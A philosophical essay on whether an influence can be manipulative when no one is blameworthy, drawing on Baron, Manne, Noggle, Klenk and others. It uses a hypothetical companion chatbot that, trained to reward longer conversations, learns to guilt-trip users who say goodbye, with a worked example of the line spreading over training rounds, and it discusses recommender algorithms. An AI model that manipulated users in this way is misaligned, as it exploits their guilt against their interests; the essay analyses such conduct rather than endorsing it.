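# Manipulative influence without a blameworthy manipulator

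## Calling an influence manipulative and blaming someone for it

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that lies somewhere between reasoning with them and forcing them. Examples include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, talking up the advantages of a choice, and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours. For a long time philosophers mentioned manipulation mostly in passing, as something that seems to undermine consent. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation after the surgeon has played on her fears may not have agreed in the way that medical ethics requires. Philosophers now study manipulation in its own right, including in advertising, politics, software and "nudges" (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards better decisions).

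Calling an influence manipulative and blaming someone for it are two judgements, and it isn't obvious that they always go together. We naturally make both at once because most familiar examples involve a manipulator, someone who wants something from another person and chooses an underhand way of getting it. But a child can work on a parent's guilt before she is old enough to answer for it, and a website can wear its visitors down without anyone having planned it. Such cases raise the question of whether an influence can be manipulative when no one is to blame for it.

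As a working definition, manipulative influence is influence on what someone believes, feels or chooses that is neither force nor fair persuasion and is open to objection because of how it works. There is disagreement about what else it requires. The definition excludes reprogramming someone's whole mind, which writers on free will also call manipulation.

### Identifying manipulation and evaluating it

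*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) divides the subject into two questions. The identification question is how to tell which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is immoral, and why. An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, if all influence other than rational argument and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then all such influence is wrong, which few people would accept.

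Most answers to the identification question fall into three groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. In the second, it is trickery that gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, as Iago does to Othello. In the third, it is pressure that stops short of coercion, such as sulking until the other person gives in.

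None of these accounts covers every case well. Trickery and pressure, such as peer pressure, can each occur without the other. Some philosophers therefore combine two kinds of account and count an influence as manipulative if it fits either one, while others doubt that manipulation has a single definition. Many accounts also require that the influencer intend something, and much of the disagreement about manipulation without a manipulator starts with that requirement.

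Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, points out a further ambiguity in the word "manipulation", which can name either the process of manipulating someone or the resulting state of that person. Manipulated behaviour is the result, and it can be a belief, a feeling or an action. People buy televisions, fall in love and burst into tears with and without manipulation, so an observer who sees only the purchase or the tears can't tell whether the person was manipulated. Most of the literature concerns the process. Klenk argues that the result needs its own account, and that we can know what a manipulator did wrong and still know very little about the person manipulated. On his account, manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice.

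### Manipulative, wrong, blameworthy

Three judgements about an influence are easy to confuse. The first classifies it as manipulative. The second is that it is wrong, or that it wrongs its target, who then has a complaint of her own. The third is that someone is blameworthy for it, meaning that it is fitting to blame them.

An influence can be manipulative without being wrong. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would say that he should have let it explode. Some philosophers say the manipulation is still *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, but that saving lives matters more. On this view, the interrogator should have used a non-manipulative method if one had been available. Others say that manipulation is only presumed wrong and that the presumption fails here, so there is no moral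 reason against it to outweigh. The second view suits misdirection in sport rather well, since nobody thinks that a footballer who feints owes the defender an apology.

One could close the gap by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, but according to the encyclopedia entry, this has not been popular. Allen Wood resists it because he thinks moral argument should start from facts about a situation that give us grounds for condemning it, and a word that already implies condemnation doesn't help us find those facts. At the other extreme, Shlomo Cohen counts much of the tact that smooths over awkward moments as manipulation, so on his view manipulation is not even typically bad. The working definition above falls between the two, since it treats manipulative influence as open to objection but possibly justified.

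Manipulation can also be wrong without causing harm. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is better off for it. Yet it seems that the friend should have found another way if there was one, which would be hard to explain if manipulation were wrong only because of the damage it does.

### When blame is fitting

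People sometimes say that a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour, or a cat for a broken vase, meaning only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets this loose sense aside and discusses the kind of blame that people direct at one another and give up when they forgive. Philosophers disagree about what this kind of blame is. Some take it to be a judgement about the person, others an emotion such as resentment, and others a change in the relationship or a form of protest. They agree more about when it is fitting.

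Only a moral agent, a being that can reflect, deliberate and decide, can be blameworthy. Earthquakes and mosquitoes clearly lack these capacities, while young children and psychopaths are harder cases. The agent must also have had control over what they did, which is why "I couldn't help it" is often a good reply to blame. And they must have known what they were doing, or be at fault for not knowing.

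The knowledge condition is harder to apply when someone may be to blame for their own ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems that we can't blame him. But if he didn't bother to read a sign above the button warning about the treadmill, his ignorance may be his own fault. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

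Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is blameworthy for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that ignoring it was wrong, or was at fault for not knowing. The same condition applies to that earlier fault, and so on. If they are right, far fewer people are blameworthy than we normally suppose. Their critics reply that a person can be blameworthy without having the relevant facts consciously in mind. For example, a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy. This dispute matters for manipulation because the stricter the knowledge condition on blame, the more manipulative influence there will be with nobody to blame for it.

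### Excuses and justifications

People accused of something can defend themselves with a justification or an excuse. In *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin (1956) gives the example of someone who drops a tea-tray. She might reply that an emotional storm was about to break out in the room, so dropping the tray was sensible. This is a justification, because she accepts responsibility but denies that she did anything bad. If she replies instead that there was a wasp, she is offering an excuse, since she admits that dropping the tray was bad but denies that it was fully her doing. As Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses*, both defences clear the accused, unlike diplomatic immunity, but philosophers have found it hard to agree on what separates them.

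Two cases from Paulina Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses* clarify the moral difference between a justification and an excuse. In the first, a villain threatens to kill your child unless you compliment his hideous sweater, and you do. The lie is justified, so it needs no excuse. In the second, police officers intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and an innocent person goes to prison. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison, so the witness was wrong to give in. Still, the way the police treated her may excuse her.

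Jay Wallace's account seems to leave no room for the witness. It holds that moral obligations primarily govern choices, and that an excuse works by showing that the person made no choice that broke one. If he is right, a manipulator with a good excuse has violated no obligation, so it seems we can't call the manipulation wrong either. Sliwa objects that this makes excuses into justifications. Tiredness and stress can excuse people, but they don't change what people ought to do. She adds that we make promises about actions. It would be odd for a parent to promise only to *choose* to pick up the child from nursery. The objection seems strong, and the witness is hard to describe without it. On Sliwa's own account, an excused act is still wrong, but the excuse shows that it did not come from the lack of a decent intention at the time.

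A person can also be blameworthy without manipulating anyone. Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji hold that blame depends on whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On that view, a salesman who thinks he is manipulating a customer but happens to be giving her sound advice could be blameworthy for a harmless act.

### How a blameworthy manipulator can be missing

Sometimes there is a manipulator, but one who has an excuse or is exempt from blame. Children manipulate, often because they have no other effective way to get what they want, and psychiatric nurses describe manipulation as part of some personality disorders. We may blame these people less, or not at all. As the encyclopedia entry on manipulation remarks, it would be strange to conclude that they are incapable of acting manipulatively.

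In other cases, many people contribute to the influence and none of them is to blame. Suppose one team at a subscription service shortens the text on the cancellation page, another moves the link to a new menu, and a third adds a reminder of everything the customer will lose. Each team has a respectable reason for its change, and none could reasonably have foreseen the combined effect. Customers find the page so confusing and discouraging that they give up and keep paying.

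In other cases, no agent seems to do any manipulating. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever produces more of some target behaviour, such as time spent on the site. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. The algorithm has no excuse and doesn't need one. Sliwa illustrates this with a murderer who drugs you, wraps your fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. You have no excuse for the killing, because you did not kill anyone. When a manipulator is excused, we know that they manipulated someone and ask whether to blame them, but in the algorithm's case it is unclear whether there was any manipulation to answer for. People did build the algorithm, and one of them may be found to have been in a position where they should have known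 better. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when something calls for blame and nobody meets the conditions for it.

### The chatbot that answers "goodbye"

An invented case brings these possibilities together. A company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to much as they would to a friend. One evening a user types "goodbye", and the chatbot answers, "I'll be alone all night. Did I do something wrong?" The user, who had meant to leave, stays. The case has four variants, which differ in how the chatbot came to give that answer.

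- Variant A: a designer at the company wrote the line in order to hold users who were about to go.
- Variant B: nobody wrote it. The company trained the chatbot by rewarding longer conversations, so that replies which kept people talking became more frequent, and the chatbot learned to answer goodbyes in this way. Nobody at the company knew.
- Variant C: the line is the product of a random fault. The chatbot printed it once and never again.
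- Variant D: the chatbot learned the line through training, as in B, but someone has since told the operator about it. The operator leaves the chatbot running as it is.

The user reads the same words and does the same thing in every variant. It is hard to see why the variants should differ if only what happened to her that evening matters, but if what matters is somebody's motive, A differs from the others from the start.

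No one meant the user to read that line in either B or C, but she read it for different reasons. According to Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), an influence nobody intends can still be non-accidental if it comes from what a system optimises for. The line appears in B because replies like it have kept people talking, whereas in C its effect on users played no part in producing it.

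Nobody in B knew, but perhaps somebody should have checked what a reward for long conversations would teach a chatbot to do, much as John should have read the sign. D removes that uncertainty, because the operator knows about the line and can change it. But the operator did not write the line and may never have wanted it. Leaving it in place might count as manipulating the user, or only as failing to protect her.

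## The view that manipulation needs a manipulator with a motive

Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona has been unfaithful, so he leaves her handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. If the handkerchief had simply fallen there, Othello might have drawn the same conclusion and killed her, but nobody would say that someone had manipulated him. Iago therefore seems to be a manipulator because of what he wanted. Mental-state accounts of manipulation build on this thought and hold that an influence is manipulative only if somebody exerts it with a certain intention or motive, which may be unconscious.

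It is hard to say which intention manipulation requires. Requiring an intention to manipulate seems too strict, since hardly anyone thinks of themselves as manipulating people. A mother who wants her grown-up son home for Christmas might remind him of everything she gave up for him. If he accused her of manipulating him, she would probably be hurt and say that she had only told him how she felt.

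### An aim and too little care

Marcia Baron proposed a less demanding requirement in a 2014 essay on the *mens rea* (the criminal law term for a "guilty mind") of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a combination of intent and recklessness is enough. The manipulator aims to get the other person to do what she wants, and she is reckless about how she does it, with too little concern for him as an agent who makes up his own mind. The mother on the phone fits this description. She is trying to get her son home, and she doesn't much mind whether he comes because he wants to see her or because he can't bear the guilt.

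On this view, manipulation requires both an aim and recklessness. If recklessness were enough, a thoughtless remark that happened to make the son feel guilty would count as manipulation. Every attempt at persuasion would count if the aim were enough, because people who offer good reasons also want to get their way.

On Baron's view, the mother can manipulate her son without intending to manipulate him *under that description*. In the philosophy of action, a single act can have several true descriptions, and the person doing it may intend it under only some of them. The mother intends to bring her son home and to talk about her sacrifices. She is also manipulating him, but she does not intend to do anything she would call manipulation. If manipulation required that intention, only people who saw their own conduct as manipulation could manipulate, and people could clear themselves by thinking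 well enough of their own methods. The definition would also be circular, since we would need to know what manipulation is before we could say what a manipulator must intend.

Baron's earlier paper *Manipulativeness* treats being manipulative as a vice of character in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how far and by what means someone tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. One objection is that a man who keeps pressing sound arguments on a woman who has asked him to stop also goes too far, but he is a nuisance and not a manipulator. The 2014 requirement handles this case better, at least if the recklessness has to concern how the other person comes to decide. He ignores her wish to be left alone, but he still wants the arguments to persuade her.

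### Joan's presents

Baron adds that a manipulator need not be aware of having the aim. Kate Manne gives an example in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014). A woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should, and the presents make them feel guilty. As Manne tells the story, Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to.

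It would be hard to believe that Joan only likes giving presents, however sincerely she said so, if the presents grew more lavish the longer a relative stayed away, the niece who visits every week got a card, and Joan sulked when a relative thanked her cheerfully but didn't apologise. Those details would answer the objection that Joan is simply generous and that her relatives feel guilty because they have neglected her. Manne had made the general point in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, presented at Bowling Green State University's *Manipulation* workshop (2012). She assumes there that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but thinks people can do something intentionally without planning it or seeing clearly what they are doing.

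Manne also uses Neal, the narrator of David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon". Unlike Joan, Neal knows that he habitually manages what other people think of him, and he hates it. His efforts to be sincere tend to become further performances. In the same chapter, Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. It is easy to read Neal this way, as someone who consciously intends to stop but has a more persistent motive to continue.

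The motive need not be selfish either. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. For example, she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Amélie means well, but Manne thinks the people she deceives would still have a fair complaint against her if they found out. In Manne's view, a manipulator may be unscrupulous or "merely obtuse", but either way she treats other people's decisions as hers to arrange.

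These cases already separate manipulation from blame. Joan doesn't know what she is doing, so whether we can blame her depends on whether she ought to have noticed. Neal knows, but it is unclear how much control he has. Other manipulators know exactly what they want and have a decent excuse for how they get it. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that manipulation by prisoners may be a normal response to incarceration, a quiet way of fighting back against a system that has taken away their freedom. Patricia Greenspan describes a similar argument about women in societies where they cannot pursue their ends openly. So on a mental-state account, an influence can be manipulative even if nobody is blameworthy for it, but there must still be a manipulator.

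### Hidden influence and trickery

Some well-known definitions of manipulation rely on a motive even though they seem to concern only the influence and not the influencer's mind. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions and that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of their examples is Uber, which regards its drivers as independent contractors and so cannot order them to keep working. When drivers tried to log off, the app showed them messages that demand was high, or that they were ten dollars short of earning $330. The $330 figure was arbitrary, but people like to reach a goal once they have one. The drivers could read the message, but they were less likely to notice why it included that number and why it worked on them.

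Plenty of influence is hidden in this sense without being manipulative. A headache can make someone turn down an invitation without her realising why. Susser and his co-authors exclude such cases by saying that manipulation steers people towards the manipulator's ends, since a headache has no ends. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield refer to motives more directly. Belohrad says that manipulators project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Whitfield says that they use methods that let them deny their real aims.

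But some manipulators don't hide what they are doing. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes it very clear what she wants and how she means to get it, and so do friends who pester someone into smoking. Whitfield replies that it is enough if manipulators can plausibly deny their intentions, but it isn't obvious that nagging requires even that. These examples count against hidden-influence accounts but not against Baron's requirement, because the teenager has an aim and cares very little about how her parents come to give in.

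Trickery accounts also began with an agent who has an aim. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle described manipulative action as an *attempt* to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A false belief falls short in this way, and so does guilt about something that was not one's fault. This definition requires a manipulator, since only an agent can attempt something. Noggle also thought at the time that what matters is whether the manipulator considers the intended beliefs and emotions faulty, while others, such as Jason Hanna, think that they must really be faulty.

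Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television preacher who announces that the end of the world is near and sells emergency rations on the same programme. She has been doing this for ten years and has become rich. If she believes every word, then on Noggle's early version of the trickery account she isn't tricking anyone. If she has never asked herself whether it is true, she isn't exactly lying either. Dunstan proposes extending the trickery account to cover bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying by the speaker's indifference to the truth. This brings trickery accounts close to Baron's view, since the preacher has an aim and doesn't care whether she gives her viewers good grounds for what she wants them to do.

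In his 2025 book, Noggle shifts the emphasis to the target and defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. In pressure, it is an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement, as when a tired parent buys the phone. By itself, this definition doesn't settle whether manipulation requires a motive. A badly placed road sign also induces mistakes, but it would be strange to say that it manipulates drivers. The badness of a mistake also may not explain why people experience manipulation as a violation. Someone who takes the wrong turning because of the sign is annoyed but doesn't feel used. A defender of the motive requirement will say that feeling used depends on there being a manipulator.

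### Resentment and bad luck

The case for keeping the requirement starts from the idea that manipulation is something one party does to another. Manne illustrates what this involves with an example in which Frank gives his acquaintance Jane earrings he has stolen. Frank has acted wrongly, and Jane might well protest, but on the owner's behalf. By contrast, someone who discovers that a friend has manipulated her has a complaint of her own, even if she ended up better off. Such a complaint has to be directed at someone, and it is difficult to see who that could be if nobody was trying to get her to do anything.

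Resentment also seems to support this view. P. F. Strawson argued that we resent people for the ill will or indifference they show us, not simply for the harm they do. He contrasted resentment with an "objective" attitude, in which we regard a person as something to manage or treat. Manne thinks that manipulators take this attitude to people who are capable of deciding for themselves. If she is right, an influence with no such attitude behind it lacks a large part of what targets of manipulation object to.

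There is some evidence about how people react when the manipulator is hard to find, but it could support either side. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), observe that when a human being manipulates us, we typically know who did it and have a rough idea of what to feel. They think people manipulated by videos, voice assistants or search results more often react with confusion, powerlessness or fatigue. This may be because there is nobody to resent, or only because people don't know who manipulated them, just as Othello doesn't resent Iago until Emilia exposes him.

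Joan's case also complicates the appeal to resentment. Her relatives may lose much of their resentment once they realise that she has no idea what she is doing, but on Manne's view she has still manipulated them. If manipulation required that resentment be *fitting*, the mental-state account would become an account of blameworthy manipulation, and it would exclude Joan and many of the prisoners. Its defenders should claim only that manipulation involves someone about whom we can ask whether she deserves resentment.

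The remaining argument is that without a motive, we can't tell manipulation from bad luck. *Manipulative Actions* includes a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that the students made no agreement, but a noisy radiator near the blackboard means they hear him better when he moves towards the door, so they look up. He ends up in the hallway through the same mental process. Yet the students have not manipulated him, and the obvious explanation is that they weren't trying to get him to do anything.

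Even some opponents of the requirement take such cases seriously. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, who want an account of manipulation without intention, discuss a man named Daniel. Another person's influence fills him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but they agree that the other person hasn't manipulated him. So bypassing someone's reasoning isn't enough for manipulation. This doesn't show that manipulation also requires a motive, because the students in the radiator story differ from the conspirators in another way. They don't look up *because* looking up moves Skinner, and this difference may be enough.

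### Loose talk about machines

A mental-state account can easily handle some cases that involve technology. A designer who builds a website to trick its visitors manipulates them with the website, much as Iago manipulates Othello with a handkerchief. The account has trouble with systems that come to influence people in ways nobody chose, such as the algorithm that tests layouts on a platform's users. If manipulation requires a motive and the algorithm has none, the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that many people will find this conclusion unappealing.

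A defender of this view can soften it by explaining why people talk about manipulative algorithms and why they are right to. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Pepp and her co-authors suggest that it may be reasonable to describe machines as though they were manipulators, even if strictly they are not. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. We already talk loosely about machines in other ways. The term "computer virus" helps people understand that a program spreads and that they shouldn't open the attachment, though nobody thinks the program is alive.

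Such talk is useful even if the system doesn't want anything. It helps us predict what the system will do. If we think of a shopping site as trying to rush its customers, we will expect a countdown clock at the checkout, and we may well find one. It also helps bring systems under scrutiny. Calling an algorithm manipulative tells its owners and the authorities that it works on people in ways we would object to in a person, and that someone should look into it.

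Joan's case raises a difficulty for this view. We attribute a motive to her because of a pattern in who gets the presents and what she does when they don't work. A system trained to keep people talking can show a similar pattern. It may flatter users who are about to leave, then plead with them if flattery fails. If Joan doesn't need to be conscious of her motive, it isn't obvious why the system would need to be conscious of its own.

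Defenders can answer that Joan's motive belongs to a person with many other wants and attitudes. She is lonely, she cares about her relatives, and one day she might admit to herself what the presents were for. That seems a reasonable way of distinguishing her from a page-testing algorithm. It is less convincing for systems that plan and pursue goals over time, and philosophers disagree about whether any of those have intentions. But a mental-state account doesn't have to exclude machines forever. A system with the right sort of aim would literally be a manipulator, though it might still be no more blameworthy than a small child.

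### Whether anything practical is left in dispute

If defenders of the requirement agree that algorithms can have manipulation-like effects, that these effects can be just as harmful as manipulation, and that we should investigate and prevent them, the remaining disagreement may seem to be only about the word "manipulation". Anne Barnhill recommends a similar attitude in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book. She thinks that when people call an online influence manipulative, we should find out what concerns them about it and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is probably good advice for someone deciding whether to change a design.

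It is less helpful to someone who wants to make an accusation, because the two sides disagree about what she has to show. Susser and colleagues recount that in 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document, which it said described how advertisers could target teenagers as young as fourteen at moments when they felt vulnerable. Facebook replied that the features were meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. If manipulation requires a motive, it matters a great deal whether that reply is true. If it doesn't, the purpose of the features matters less than their effect on any teenagers who saw the advertisements.

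The requirement may also reward ignorance, since a company that never examines what its algorithm has learned can truthfully say that it never wanted users to be treated that way. The encyclopedia entry mentions a way to close this loophole, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. On this proposal, the designer is a manipulator because she was careless, not because she wished to mislead anyone. This is a considerable concession, since she could then manipulate people by a method she had never thought of. But Baron's requirement already partly allows for this, because the recklessness in her account concerns how people pursue their aims, and a designer can be reckless by leaving the choice of method to a machine.

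This affects the verdict on the chatbot that answers "goodbye". Variant A is manipulation because the designer wanted to hold users, whether or not she thought of it as manipulating them. In C there is only a fault, so the user was unlucky but not manipulated. In B nobody intended the line, but the people who rewarded long conversations did want users to stay. If they were reckless about how the chatbot would bring that about, then on Baron's requirement they may have manipulated the user without knowing how. If they took reasonable care, nobody manipulated the user. In D the operator is now manipulating users if he leaves the chatbot running because the line keeps them talking. If he just hasn't got round to fixing it, he has only failed to protect them.

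## The view that manipulation lies in how an influence comes about

In 2014, Anne Barnhill proposed a definition of manipulation that leaves out the influencer's state of mind. On this definition, manipulating someone means directly influencing their beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that typically aren't in that person's interest, or probably aren't in the circumstances. As in Noggle's early trickery account, a false belief is one example of falling short. But Barnhill's definition concerns only the effect on the target and doesn't require an attempt.

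In an example from Barnhill, which Klenk quotes in a 2021 paper, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike believes that she ought to feel that guilty. If manipulation required him to think the emotion faulty, he would not have manipulated her. On Barnhill's definition, whatever Mike believes, he has manipulated Janice if her guilt really is excessive and feeling it is likely to be bad for her.

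This definition is too broad, although it looks promising for recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a user sees next, since they may have no opinions about anybody's emotions. If a woman mistakes a streak of mud on her wall for a crack, the mud hasn't manipulated her, even though it has given her a false belief of a kind that is typically bad for the person who has it. She might pay for a repair when she only needed to wipe the wall with a wet cloth.

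The same problem arises with the case of Daniel, which Pepp and her co-authors raise against accounts of manipulation that don't require intentions in their post for Cardiff University. A stranger at dinner who happened to look very much like Daniel's former partner filled him with a desire to get drunk, and may not even have noticed him.

Requiring that the influencer be a person wouldn't help. It would exclude the mud but not the stranger, and it would also exclude the algorithms that prompted the search for a new definition. Requiring that the influencer *do* something wouldn't help either. Suppose the stranger's face had left Daniel unmoved, but the stranger had laughed exactly as Daniel's partner used to. Laughing is something people do, but this laugh still wouldn't be manipulation.

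### The explanatory condition

Pepp and her co-authors keep the idea that manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. In the same Cardiff University post, they add that this influence must help to explain why the behaviour occurs. On the resulting view, a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if

- it tends to influence what others do in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
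- its tendency to have this kind of influence partly explains its presence.

The second requirement, the explanatory condition, excludes the mud, which was splashed there and would be there even if nobody could mistake it for a crack. It also excludes the stranger, because Daniel's likely reaction to the stranger's face does not explain why it looks as it does.

Recommender systems can meet the explanatory condition. In the post's example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows users of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others are appalled but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen. But the algorithm meets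 the condition, since it shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

Deliberate manipulation can also meet the explanatory condition. Iago leaves the handkerchief where he does because he foresees what Othello will make of it. His foresight connects the effect to the behaviour, as training does in the Instagram case. Manne's Joan could meet the condition if her presents grow more lavish because they make her relatives feel guilty, and we wouldn't have to settle what she secretly wants. On this view, an intention is one of several things that can satisfy the condition.

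Foresight can be mistaken, though. Suppose an advertiser pays for subliminal messages that have no effect on anyone. He uses them because he believes they work, but they have no tendency to influence people, so such a tendency can't explain why he uses them. He has tried to manipulate his audience and failed, which seems an acceptable result for the view.

### How a guilt trip can spread without a plan

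Suppose a companion chatbot answers a user's goodbye with either a plain farewell or a line that makes the user feel guilty for leaving. At first, it uses the guilt line 10% of the time. The guilt line keeps 80% of users talking, and the plain farewell keeps 50%. The company's training method rewards a reply whenever the user stays, and in the next round the chatbot uses each reply in proportion to the rewards that reply earned.

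Of 1,000 goodbyes in the first round, 100 get the guilt line, and 80 of those users stay. The other 900 get the plain farewell, and 450 of those users stay. The guilt line accounts for 80 of the 530 rewards, so its share rises from 10% to about 15%.

The later rounds are easier to follow in odds, meaning the share of guilt lines divided by the share of plain farewells. The odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and every round multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After *n* rounds they are therefore

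odds = (1/9) × 1.6ⁿ.

After five rounds the odds are about 1.17, a share of 54%. After ten they are about 12.2, a share of 92%. Nobody has written the line into the design or decided that the chatbot should use it more.

Now suppose the company rewards every reply equally, whether or not the user stays. Each round then multiplies the odds by 1, so the share remains 10% however many rounds there are. The line is just as effective as before and still keeps 80% of the users who read it.

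This contrast tests the explanatory condition because it varies only the link between the line's effect and its use. Both chatbots start the same, and the line works equally well on their users. If the guilt line becomes common only when staying is rewarded, then it is common *because* it makes people stay. After ten rounds, roughly nine in ten of the guilt lines that users read would not have appeared under equal rewards. Real training is messier, but a company could in principle run the same comparison by training two copies of a system, without asking anyone what they had intended.

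The comparison can mislead if the line is rewarded for some other feature. Suppose the company rewards long replies and the guilt line happens to be longer than the plain farewell. The line would spread just as before, but not because of its effect on users. One way to check is to train another copy on users who aren't moved by the line. If it spreads there too, its effect on users wasn't the reason.

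The chatbot with equal rewards still uses the guilt line on one user in ten, perhaps because it picked the line up from human writing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models' training text contains manipulative behaviour, which models can learn to imitate. Some people first wrote such lines because guilt works, so the line's effect may indirectly explain why the chatbot uses it. But a novelist who gives the line to a clinging lover wants to portray him, not to make her readers feel guilty. The explanatory condition doesn't specify how far back the explanation may reach, and this seems to matter for imitated guilt trips.

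### The difference from good teaching

A teacher who finds that one explanation of fractions works and another doesn't will keep the one that works. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. Its choices, like the guilt line, are there because of their effect on people, but calling them manipulative for that reason would be absurd.

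So being selected for an effect may be necessary for manipulation, but it is not sufficient. Pepp and her co-authors add that the influence must be of a kind that bypasses rational decision-making. This condition separates the exercises from the guilt line well enough, since the exercises make students think.

It is less clear that bypassing works as a general test. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that we accept many things without deliberating, such as what someone tells us when we have no reason to doubt them. If a navigation app learned to phrase directions so that people followed them without deliberating, it would be odd to call this manipulation. Klenk adds that peer pressure and charm don't always seem to bypass reason. A student who drinks to keep his place in a fraternity house may have weighed his options carefully.

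A better addition seems to be that the influence works whether or not the person has a good reason to go along with it. If the maths system is rewarded when students can solve new problems, it can't do well for long unless they understand something. But if it were rewarded for the minutes they spend in the app, it might learn to hand out badges and warn students that they are about to lose a ten-day streak, which could keep them at their desks long after the exercises had stopped teaching them anything. The guilt line, like the streak warning, can hold a user who badly needs to sleep as easily as one with a free evening.

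### Indifference to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) uses a similar idea to define manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. Revealing reasons to someone means showing her the considerations in favour of what you want her to do, believe or feel. Klenk calls this the indifference view because it holds that manipulators choose whatever works and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons.

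In Klenk's 2021 account, a manipulator aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do so. By 2024 he reads "purpose" functionally, so it no longer has to be in anybody's mind. For example, some subscription pages make it easy to sign up and very hard to cancel. Their function is to lock customers in, and this explains the design even if no one at the company set out to achieve it.

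Sometimes someone did intend the effect. Klenk cites Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said that the people building Facebook had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. But Klenk thinks that intention is only tenuously connected to what any particular user sees. It may be easier to establish what a page does and why it has survived than to trace the page to a remark someone made years earlier.

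Klenk's example of automated A/B testing falls between deliberate and accidental influence. An A/B test shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and records which does better, and some tools then adopt the winner automatically. A shop owner may only want a page that sells, but end up with one that deceives or exhausts her customers. She meant to influence them but didn't choose how, and on Klenk's view her indifference to the method can be enough for her to have acted manipulatively. He suggests that where a system makes all the choices, the system itself may function manipulatively.

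Asking how an influence came about is useful because the influence itself often doesn't show whether it is manipulative. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He therefore doubts that a program could reliably detect manipulation from the words alone. The companion chatbot's line is more suspicious, but we still learn a lot by finding out whether the chatbot was rewarded for keeping users.

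The indifference view and the explanatory condition disagree about some cases. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she chose the arguments only for their effectiveness. The view of Pepp and her co-authors implies that it isn't, at least if the arguments engage the voters' reasoning. Klenk is right that the voters were lucky, since she would have told them something else if it had polled better. Still, they accepted the arguments because they were good. It seems more natural to call her insincere than to say she manipulated them. The functional reading makes the difficulty worse, because it implies that a sales system that had learned to give customers excellent reasons only because they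 sell would be manipulative too.

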